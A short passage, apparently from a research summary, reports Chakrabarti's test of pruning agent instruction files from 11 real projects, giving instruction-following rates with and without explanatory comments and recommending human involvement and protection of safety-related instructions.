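Chakrabarti also tried this on instruction files from 11 real projects, with comments reconstructed from each project's history. Agents followed 44.2% of the relevant instructions after pruning with comments and 37.6% after pruning without them. With the original files they followed 42.1%, so pruning with comments improved on the unpruned files by only about two points. Chakrabarti warns that automatic deletion will sometimes remove instructions that had a good reason, and recommends keeping a person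 involved and excluding safety-related instructions from automatic deletion.
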